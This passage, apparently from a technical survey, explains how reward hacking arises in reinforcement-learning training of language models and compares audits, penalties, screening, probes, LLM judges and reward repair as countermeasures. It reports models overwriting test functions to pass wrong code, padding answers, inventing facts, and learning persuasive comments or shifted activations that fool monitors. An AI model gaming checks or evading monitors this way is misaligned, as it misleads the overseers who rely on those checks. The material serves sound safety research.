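With the verifier's reward alone, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. Audits reversed this. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, and required an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293.

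The projection contributed less. Raw correction finished slightly ahead at both audit rates, although each run's final test had only 128 answers, so one percentage point is about one answer. Projection improved correctness faster. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0 per cent with projection and 65.6 per cent without it. Most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which answers were wrong, however the researchers used that knowledge.

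This was an easy case for audits. There was one obvious way to cheat, the model had already practised it, and the auditor was a program that had the right answer and never made a mistake. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would also take a lot of work in a commercial training run. If half of the roughly 25,000 outputs in each of Xiaomi's training steps were accepted, that would mean more than 3,000 audits per step.

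In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that projected correction failed on a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. The original method wrecked the policy within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimiser. With the adapted projection, cheating still rose from about 25 per cent of outputs to 64.8 per cent. The same correction without the projection reduced cheating to 15.2 per cent.

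Li and colleagues point out that the projected correction leaves the verifier's reward in place, so every step still reinforces the cheating. The result comes from a single run of an adapted method and does not contradict a theorem about exact gradients, but it casts doubt on the aim of preserving acceptance. When many of the verifier's acceptances are errors, a developer may have to let the acceptance rate fall for a while to get rid of them.

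### Where outside information can come from

Programs, not people, did the auditing in both language-model experiments. In one, Li and colleagues used a stricter program to check the model's expression against the original numbers and target. In the other, they used each programming problem's real test suite to check answers that had passed a weaker test. A check is useful as an audit if it can detect errors the verifier misses. A second set of median tests with only odd-length lists would agree with the first every time, and so would a person who looked at the test results without reading the code.

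*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gives another example of an automated second check. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only the labels, so models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. The shortcut disappeared when training included a second check that required an answer to stay correct on logically equivalent versions of the task.

Developers can also look for errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. In the median example, this could expose the missing even-length test.

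*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well checking a verifier before training predicts what happens during training. Models had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. The researchers could compute the right explanation exactly for all 124,416 possible requests. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise extra features. When the researchers gave it pairs of explanations of known quality before any training, it preferred the worse one about 21 per cent of the time.

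Training against that verifier had the predicted effect. The model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The advance check predicted the kind of failure well across several set-ups, but the amount of damage varied. The check also required knowing the right explanations, which developers rarely do outside such artificial tasks.

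The verifier's error rate is a weaker kind of outside information. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier's mistakes as random, with one rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting correct ones, and uses these rates to correct the update. But a test suite without even-length lists errs in the same way every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that such systematic errors can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate does not reliably predict which will happen.

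Wrongly rejected answers also weaken the guarantee for projected audit correction. If the verifier rejects some correct functions because of their output format, training makes those functions rarer. Total correctness can then fall even as the correction reduces accepted errors. Auditing only accepted answers would not reveal this, so someone also has to check a sample of rejected answers.

The auditor, whether a program or a person, can also be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a strict verifier with blind spots would push the model towards them. Even after someone adds an even-length test to the median task, the test results cannot reveal what else the tests leave out.

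## Deleting, zeroing or penalising a flagged answer

When an audit or a reviewer finds that a passing answer is wrong, the developer has to decide how to treat it in the training update. Some developers set the reward to zero, while the team behind IQuest-Q1 leaves confirmed hacks out of training. A developer could also make the reward negative, so that a hack scores worse than an answer that simply fails. The choice also affects the other answers to the same prompt, because a widely used training method scores each answer relative to the rest.

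### One group of four answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It starts from the difference used earlier, an answer's score minus the average for its group (all the answers to the same prompt), and divides that by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For an answer i with score rᵢ, the result is the answer's advantage:

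Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The advantage takes the place of Ψ in the update rule given earlier. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, puts groups with different spreads on a common scale.

The four median functions from the earlier example form such a group. The two correct functions and the middle-position function each score 1, and the one that crashes scores 0. The table shows the advantages if a reviewer leaves the middle-position function's score alone and if she overrules it in each of three ways. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not experimental results.

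| Treatment of the middle-position function | Each correct function | Middle-position function | Crashing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its score of 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Score it 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Delete it | +0.71 | none | −1.41 |
| Score it −1 | +0.91 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

Overruling one answer changes the training signal for all the others, even though their scores stay the same. The correct functions get a larger advantage under every kind of override. Scoring the middle-position function −1 lowers the group's average so far that the update hardly discourages crashing any more. If the reviewer scores it −3 instead, the average drops to −0.25. The crashing function's score of 0 is then above average, so its advantage becomes +0.15 and the update makes crashing more likely.

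These side effects are smaller in larger groups. If 12 of 16 functions pass and the reviewer zeroes one of them, the advantage of each function that had already failed moves only from −1.73 to −1.48. The side effects grow if she flags many answers in the same group.

Results differ on hard prompts, where the hack may be the only one of four answers to pass. The scores are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the hack has an advantage of +1.73. Zeroing the hack's score leaves four equal scores, and deleting the hack leaves three. Every remaining advantage is zero in both cases, so the model learns nothing from the group, and the hack is neither reinforced nor discouraged. A score of −1 does discourage the hack, giving it an advantage of −1.73, but it also gives each of the three failed answers an advantage of +0.58. The model learns to prefer failing over cheating, which may be what the developer wants,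 but it also learns to repeat three wrong answers.

Missing a hack on a hard prompt is a serious mistake. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone passing answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each passing answer when half of them pass. Lambert describes a 2025 proposal to drop the division for this reason, which would reduce these advantages to +0.94 and +0.50. But a rare correct answer to a hard question, which may be worth learning from, would also lose weight.

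In the table, "deleting" the hack means removing it before the software computes the average. It could also mean computing all four advantages with the hack included and then leaving the hack out of the update. The other three answers would then keep their original advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73.

In rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates a selection of its own answers and each selected answer counts equally, so removing a hack does not change the weight of the others. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) filters out suspected hacks before training. It reports that a loophole in the prompts of a mathematics dataset cut a small model's true accuracy to 5.7 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent when trained on clean prompts, and that filtering reduced this loss.

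### When the reviewer misses some hacks

Reviewers do not catch everything. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain kind of hack with probability d and scores it −L, and a hack she misses keeps its reward of 1. The hack's expected reward is

(1 − d) · 1 + d · (−L) = 1 − d(1 + L)

Suppose also that honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time and so earn 0.4 on average. If L is 1, a hack that the reviewer catches half the time earns an average of 0, and training discourages it. A hack that she catches a tenth of the time earns 0.8, twice as much as honest work. These numbers are again only illustrative, but the override favours hacks that are harder to spot, even if all the reviewer's flags are correct.

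Hacking earns less reward on average than honest work when d, the share of hacks the reviewer catches, exceeds (1 − s)/(1 + L), where s is the honest success rate and a caught hack scores −L. With s at 0.4, she must catch more than 60 per cent of hacks if she zeroes them, 30 per cent if she scores them −1, and 15 per cent if she scores them −3. On harder problems, where only a tenth of honest attempts succeed, she must catch more than 45 per cent even with a score of −1.

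When the reviewer deletes the hacks she catches, they drop out of the comparison, but the ones she misses still score 1, which is more than honest attempts earn on average. In this simple model, hacking therefore still becomes more common at any detection rate below 100 per cent, though more slowly as she catches more.

### Penalties and screening compared

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested both approaches on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The model had to solve medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A flaw in the set-up let the model replace that function with its own version, and a version that checked nothing earned full reward.

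Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09 per cent of answers. After 200 training steps with no override, it replaced them to pass off a wrong solution in about 79 per cent of answers. In another 14 per cent, it replaced them even though its solution was correct.

The researchers then flagged hacks during training. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from flagged answers equal to the reward for a correct solution, and in others they excluded flagged answers from the update. The penalty only cancelled the hack's reward, so a detected hack scored the same as an honest failure, which is zeroing in the terms of the table above. However, an honest failure that the detector flagged by mistake had no reward to cancel, so the penalty took its score well below zero.

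The researchers tested several detectors, with three runs for each set-up. With perfect labels, hacking stayed near 0 per cent under the penalty and reached 0.9 per cent under screening. When they made the labels wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent. They also used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe was only about 80 per cent accurate during training, yet no penalty run learned to hack, while one screening run did.

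The last detector was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks but flagged so many honest answers that its overall accuracy was about 50 per cent. The penalty still gave some protection, whereas the model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. Across all detectors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

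At equal detector strength, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty. The researchers suggest that this is because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer. When the detector wrongly flags a good solution, a penalty pushes the model away from every line of it, while screening only discards it. But screening can discard too much. In one run, the detector eventually removed more than half of the answers, and the hacks it missed dominated the rest.

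A run tends either to avoid the hack or to learn it thoroughly, so three runs per set-up is very few. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the work with ten runs per set-up and 400 steps instead of 200. This time, screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels.

Hacking spread even though no hack ever entered an update, because the labels covered only answers that replaced the tests and were also wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but still solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned their reward, so the habit of replacing tests grew. Once the model had that habit, it only had to stop solving the problem to produce a hack. The earlier experiment had shown hacking rise slowly under perfect screening, and the longer runs probably gave it time to accelerate. A reviewer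 who deletes hacks should therefore consider also deleting correct answers that replace the tests, and the researchers recommend pairing screening with a detector that flags too many answers rather than too few.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The follow-up also tested penalties from two detectors that had not seen this particular hack. One was a probe trained on examples of deception in other tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, a much larger model working from a general description of reward hacking. With either detector, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Wong and colleagues compared these results with simulated detectors that made random mistakes. For the simulated detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, they calculated what a hack and an honest attempt would earn. A correct solution earned 3 points, working code earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3.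 Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The first row of the table shows their result, and the other rows apply the same calculation to the other detectors, using error rates measured before training.

| Detector | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
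| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By these calculations, the probe was too weak to make hacking less rewarding than honest work, even if the model had never learned to evade it. The judge made the two about equally rewarding. The simulated detector with 70 per cent accuracy should have been the worst of all at making hacking less rewarding than honest work, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the real detectors. Something besides the average error rate must therefore matter, and the researchers' explanation is that a model cannot learn to exploit random mistakes.

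For example, suppose half of all hacks come with a reassuring explanation and half do not. One reviewer misses half of each kind at random, while another catches every hack without an explanation and misses every hack with one. Both catch 50 per cent at the start. If a detected hack scores −1 and an undetected one scores +1, both kinds are worth 0 on average under the first reviewer. Under the second, unexplained hacks are worth −1 and explained ones +1, so training replaces unexplained hacks with explained ones, and she soon catches almost none.

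In the runs that the judge monitored, 29 per cent of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5 per cent in unmonitored runs. Printed test cases with neat labels appeared in 21 per cent of monitored hacks and 5 per cent of unmonitored ones. Comments admitting that the code was broken or unfinished appeared in only 6 per cent of monitored hacks, compared with 42 per cent of unmonitored ones. Such admissions had made the judge more likely to recognise a hack. Each feature alone had only a weak statistical link to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the failure. The judge had been instructed to ignore explanations and look at what the code did.

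Over three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same answers, so a second opinion helped less than one might expect. Testing the judges before training did not identify the best one either. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about 85 and 86 per cent accurate beforehand, but the model trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of problems, while the one trained under Qwen3 235B solved only 12.7 per cent.

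When penalised using the probe, the model first produced the kinds of hacks that the probe had always tended to miss. Later its internal activations shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to text it would previously have flagged. A penalty encourages this because, of two equally wrong answers, the one the probe misses gets a higher reward. Screening removes the flagged answer from the comparison, and the researchers found no such shift in activations when they screened with a probe. The model still learned the kinds of hacks that the probe had tended to miss from the start.

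The earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since its imperfect probe did better than more accurate labels with random errors. That probe had learned from examples of this exact hack, and the researchers suspect that it also responded to early signs of hacking. Systematic mistakes are apparently less harmful if the detector errs towards flagging behaviour that leads to the hack. In the follow-up, a probe trained on the same task again suppressed hacking. But when the order of the training data changed, the model's activations shifted away from what the probe could detect, although hacking did not become common.

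The same danger exists when the detector monitors a model's reasoning. Wong and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising signs of reward hacking in a model's chain of thought can leave the hacking in place and teach the model to hide it.

### How hard to penalise

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. Small penalties did not stop the model from hacking, even though it occasionally lost reward. Larger ones worked better against hacking but sometimes led the model to stop trying to solve the problems. This happened in 40 per cent of runs that combined the largest penalty with a sliding scale, under which nearly every answer lost some reward. In those runs, the model returned its input unchanged, printed "Hello, world!" or filled the page with blank lines.

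This collapse happens because each answer is scored against its group's average. When the detector penalises most of the answers in a group, a useless answer that escapes the penalty is above average, so the update reinforces it, as it did the crashing function above. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, nearly all the flags were false alarms.

Developers can also make honest attempts more likely to be rewarded by using easier problems. When the model could initially solve 49 per cent of the problems instead of 20 per cent, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the harder set. Those runs began hacking about 70 steps later. This agrees with the formula, in which a higher honest success rate lowers the detection rate that the reviewer needs. Easier problems may teach the model less, although in this experiment the final models trained on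 them did slightly better on the common test.

The researchers then combined these lessons in a medical advice task, where the model could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. They used easier questions, screening and a probe with a much lower threshold for flagging. This reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. In a test on separate examples, the probe had flagged 48 per cent of honest answers at that threshold, so screening can evidently work despite many false alarms if enough good answers remain.

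The same approach had little effect when a probe flagged answers in a third task, writing short biographies, where the model learned to invent facts because the reward gave too much weight to detail. Beforehand, the probe had caught 68 per cent of biographies with invented facts, but it caught only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as the hack spread. A penalty based on a stronger judge stopped the inventions, but only 32 per cent of the claims in the resulting biographies were supported, compared with 49 per cent when the researchers corrected the weights in the reward.

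### Hacks that nobody flags

A detector may catch every hack of one kind and none of another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with Qwen3-8B and a version of the number puzzle that Li and colleagues used. The model had to return both a solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the problem. The detector flagged every test that always passed and nothing else.

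Without a penalty, the model used trivial tests in most of its answers. With a penalty, it never used them, but it removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26 per cent of answers, up from 1.6 per cent before reinforcement learning. A developer who looked only at the flags would have missed this and concluded that the problem was solved. The size of the penalty made little difference, as one would expect from the formula, because the expected reward is 1 for any value of L when d is 0.

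In one of the paper's smaller experiments, a very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave it a bonus for using the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The detector flagged all of them except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

Ward and colleagues propose a fourth treatment for flagged answers. They add two sets of parameters to the model, let flagged answers update only one set, and remove that set after training. Like the projected audit correction of Moya and colleagues, this method uses the flags to change the update and leaves the reward alone, so an undetected answer gets no extra reward. In the number puzzle, the finished model hardly ever cheated, even in ways the detector could not detect. Its success rate on a version without loopholes was about 16 percentage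 points higher than before training.

The method works only if the unflagged hacks are similar enough to the flagged ones for the same removable parameters to absorb both. It also needs a second training task without loopholes. The researchers used LeetCode problems, but many of the developers described above had no task they could confidently call free of loopholes.

### When the reviewer is wrong

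Software raised the flags in all of these experiments. A human reviewer may have knowledge that the software lacks, such as what a median is, but her mistakes affect the update in the same way. Suppose the third median function is correct but written in an unusual style, and she mistakes it for a hack. As in the first table, zeroing its reward gives it an advantage of −1.00, and scoring it −1 gives it an advantage of −1.51. Either choice pushes the model away from a correct function. If she deletes it, the model loses one good example.

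A developer has reason to match the treatment to her confidence that a flagged answer is a hack. Deleting a doubtful answer limits the harm if she is wrong, and zeroing or penalising makes more sense once she has an input on which the function fails. But deletion only withholds reinforcement, so a developer who deletes every doubtful case may never discourage the hack. It would help to know how much each policy harms honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) measures this for two probes by recording the average penalty on honest, passing answers in the second half of training. Developers could keep the same record for human reviewers, provided that someone else rechecks a sample of the reviewers' decisions.

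A reviewer's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Someone with two minutes per answer may rely on the explanation, the tidiness of the code or the model's apparent confidence, all of which training can change. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on rewards derived from human preferences made models better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves.

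The more recent experiments with language-model judges show in more detail how this can happen. For example, comments that disclose a fault disappear. These experiments are only indirect evidence about people, who may notice a replaced test function that a model overlooks, or may tire after fifty answers when a model would not. Still, judges that had taken no part in training lost accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on a panel. If several reviewers all trust well-documented code, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

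A reviewer who runs the middle-position function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 can see that it gives the wrong answer, however persuasive its comments are. She depends less on the model's presentation than a reviewer who only reads the code and its explanation. Her accuracy still needs checking throughout training, because later answers may differ from those she judged reliably at the start. One way is to keep mixing answers whose correctness is already known into her queue, taking new ones from the current model each time.

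## Correcting the reward function from human judgements

Changing scores one at a time is slow when the same fault keeps recurring. An engineer who understands the fault can rewrite the rule, as with the missing test for medians. But people can often tell that one behaviour is better than another without being able to state a rule for it, so researchers have looked for ways to turn such judgements into a lasting correction. The correction is often a number added to the existing reward, so it helps to know which additions change which behaviour earns the most reward.

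### Additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Additions to a reward function can go wrong when a model takes many steps to finish a task and earns reward along the way. Suppose a trainer gives a dog a large reward for walking along a path and into a house. To speed up learning, the trainer adds a bonus of 1 point for every step towards the house. The dog can now step back and forth, gaining a point each time it steps forward. If the walk can go on long enough, this earns more reward than going into the house.

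In 1998, researchers rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and the agent rode in a loop, collecting the reward over and over. A coding agent that earned a bonus whenever a failing test passed could do the same by repeatedly breaking and repairing the test.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids the problem:

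F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state (the situation the agent is in) before a step, and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function the designer chooses that gives every state a number. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

For the dog, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so that it is −4 at the start and 0 in the house. If γ is 1, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1, and a round trip earns nothing. For any γ, the discounted bonuses over n steps add up to

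F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A walk that ends in the house therefore earns a total bonus of 4, however many times the dog circled first. The bonus raises the value of all these walks equally and leaves the best one where it was.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as changing the learner's initial estimates of each action's value, so the bonus in effect suggests which actions to try first.

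A potential-based bonus cannot correct a faulty reward, because whatever behaviour was best under the original reward stays best. To overrule the reward, a developer has to add a term that is not potential-based, and so gives up the guarantee against loops.

A model that gives a single answer to a prompt acts only once, so a potential-based bonus adds the same amount to every answer to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels the bonus.

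### Praise as a message

People who give feedback step by step tend to create the loops that Ng and colleagues warned about. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gave 39 online participants a version of the dog's task. In a nine-tile garden, the dog had to follow a path to the house without entering the flowerbeds. Participants saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats.

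The researchers also asked participants which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile overall. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that would let a dog benefit from going round in circles. Some rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. Others rewarded only correct moves but counted leaving a flowerbed as one, so a dog could be scolded for walking in and then praised for walking out.

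Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards as messages. A treat means "that was right", and the teacher expects the learner to work out what she wants. The researchers built simulated learners that do this by calculating how probable each possible target behaviour π* is, given the history h of moves and feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would give feedback fᵢ to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Extra praise does no harm to a learner that uses this product to infer π*, because it only confirms what the teacher wants. For a learner that maximises reward, the same praise adds to the total being maximised.

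In later experiments, with 180 participants each, people trained both reward-maximising learners and learners that interpreted feedback as a message. They could teach either kind to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went on into the house. A simulated teacher succeeded with all the reward-maximising learners by rewarding only the final step into the house and punishing them for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. The human teachers did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when learners exploited it, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the type of learner best at exploiting it.

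Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) similarly found, in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, that people expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one.

The study used online participants and cartoon dogs. An engineer who knows reinforcement learning would probably spot a loop in a garden of nine tiles, but she might miss one in a coding session with hundreds of steps. The usual training update treats her scores as quantities to maximise, so if she gives partial credit to show the model that it is on the right track, she may be rewarding it for staying partway through the task.

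### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

People also judge the same action differently at different times. In experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the learner's current policy influenced the numerical feedback people gave. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), trainers often praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the learner can do better.

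A reviewer might give the middle-position function +1 for encouragement while the model mostly writes functions that crash, then −1 a month later, when the model usually handles even-length lists. If a developer fits one fixed reward function to both marks, the marks average to zero.

The marks make sense as advantages. Suppose the function is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The function's advantage is +0.3 when the model's answers are worth 0.2 on average, and −0.3 when they are worth 0.8. MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH, which uses the person's feedback directly in place of the advantage, the quantity Ψ in the update rule. They showed that with such feedback COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent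 Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, warns that a learner can forget what it has learned if the training method ignores how people give feedback.

Ho and colleagues' participants did something partly similar. When a dog had followed the path perfectly for several days, they gave it a smaller reward for each correct step but did not stop rewarding it.

An old override may reflect a reviewer's disappointment with a particular model more than a fault in the answer, so developers who collect overrides to build a lasting correction should record which version of the model each one concerned. Asking reviewers which of two outputs is better partly avoids this problem, because they judge both at the same time and against each other.

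### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct a reward that a person has already written. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It keeps the written proxy and adds a learned correction g:

corrected reward = proxy + g

The correction is a neural network that gives a number for each step the agent takes. It starts at zero, so the first round of training uses the proxy as written. Each round then goes as follows:

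1. The developers train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. They run this policy and a reference policy, and record complete runs of each. The reference might be an older controller or a model that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Someone compares runs from the two policies, pair by pair, and says which is better.
4. The developers refit g to all the comparisons so far, and the next round begins.

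Even a poor reference gives the judge something to compare the trained policy with, so behaviour that exploits the proxy stands out.

Fitting g means minimising a loss with three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs the proxy ranked correctly + λ₂ · average of g(τ preferred)² over pairs it ranked wrongly

Here τ is a run and g(τ) is the total correction over that run. L_pref is the ordinary loss for learning from preferences, which trains the corrected reward to agree with the judge. Its formula is the same as for a reward model, but with the total rewards of two runs in place of the scores of two drafts. The second term penalizes any correction to runs that the original proxy ranked correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the third term penalizes changes to the better run, so that most of the correction falls on the worse one.

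Either lowering the worse run's reward or raising the better run's reward can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions, A, B and C, and the reference policy always picks C.

| Action | True worth | Proxy | After lowering A | After raising C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The agent first picks A, and the judge prefers C. If the developers lower the reward for A, the agent moves on to B, the best action, which nobody has yet compared with anything. If they raise the reward for C instead, the agent copies the reference and never tries B. Lowering works here because the proxy reward was far too high for A and roughly right for the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking also involve a proxy reward that is too high for something. They divide λ₁ and λ₂ by the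 number of correctly ranked pairs, so that the preference for lowering fades as comparisons accumulate and the method can still correct a proxy reward that is too low.

The method can also stop too early. Suppose there were a fourth action, worth 12, that the proxy scored at only 5. After the first correction, the agent picks B and the judge prefers B to C. The proxy already ranks them that way, so no further correction follows and the agent never finds the fourth action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, without extra exploration, once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference. The proof assumes error-free judgements covering every possible pair of runs. They also describe a version with extra exploration and stronger guarantees in simple settings, but it is impractical in complex environments and they left it out of their main experiments.

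### Four simulated environments

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known faults in the proxy.

| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | What the agent did | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Left out the political cost of restrictions | Kept strict lockdowns when few people were infected | Imitated real governments |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money | Imitated a few runs of a standard controller |
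| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the slip road so that other cars could not join | Imitated a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counted tomatoes as watered when the agent stood at a sprinkler | Stayed at the sprinkler | Watered only some of the tomatoes |

They compared it with five alternatives. One used the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues, optimising the faulty proxy while keeping the policy close to the reference, and needed no preference comparisons. Two learned a reward from scratch. The other two, like the method being tested, added a correction to the proxy, but they used the ordinary preference loss.

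After two rounds of correction, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative on three of the four tasks. On traffic control, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each. The main comparison used three runs per method. When the researchers added six more, PBRR's lead over every alternative they reran was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic control.

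The tomato task shows how a reward learned from scratch can go wrong. After 1,800 comparisons, all favouring runs that visited more tomatoes, the learned reward gave the agent credit each time it entered a square with a tomato, whereas the true reward counted only the first visit. The agent stayed in one tomato square and kept collecting reward, in a loop much like the dog's, although the simulated judge had not tried to encourage progress.

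Adding a correction to the reward was not enough by itself. One alternative method compared only runs of its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. Some runs watered more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the upper half of the grid. With the ordinary loss instead of its own, PBRR came to overvalue whatever the reference policy did. The quality of the reference policy mattered less, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well. But PBRR did not recover good performance on the tomato task when it started from a random proxy reward, which carried no information about the goal.

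A program, rather than people, generated every preference in these comparisons from the environment's true reward, with some random error. Performance on the tomato task held up when the researchers increased the error slightly, but fell when they doubled the noise setting. At the doubled setting, a comparison that was judged correctly 90 per cent of the time would be judged correctly only 75 per cent of the time. Random error is also the easier kind to handle, as the experiments with imperfect detectors showed. The simulation left out human habits such as rewarding effort, losing patience or changing standards as the agent improves. PBRR may well cope with such habits, but these experiments did not test this.

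The corrected reward can also fail under longer training. The researchers used it to train new policies from scratch, which worked in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. Training for longer than during the repair improved results in the pandemic task and did not harm them in the traffic task, but performance in the insulin task eventually declined. The repair had fixed the faults that emerged within a certain amount of training, and further training apparently exposed others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

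### Reading an override as evidence

PBRR trusts the written proxy except where comparisons contradict it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, trust it less. They treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which she may have expressed badly, and infer the true reward from it:

P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r, M) · P(r)

Here r is a candidate for the true reward, r̃ is the proxy reward the designer wrote, and M is the environment she wrote it for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers are likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. A candidate r therefore becomes more probable if training on r̃ in M would produce behaviour that scores highly under r.

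The result is a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. The candidates mostly agree in familiar situations but may disagree elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should plan to avoid states where they disagree widely. For example, the odd-length tests fit both a developer who wants the higher of the two middle values and one who wants their average. An agent that considered both possible would have a reason to ask which one the developer wants before handling the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

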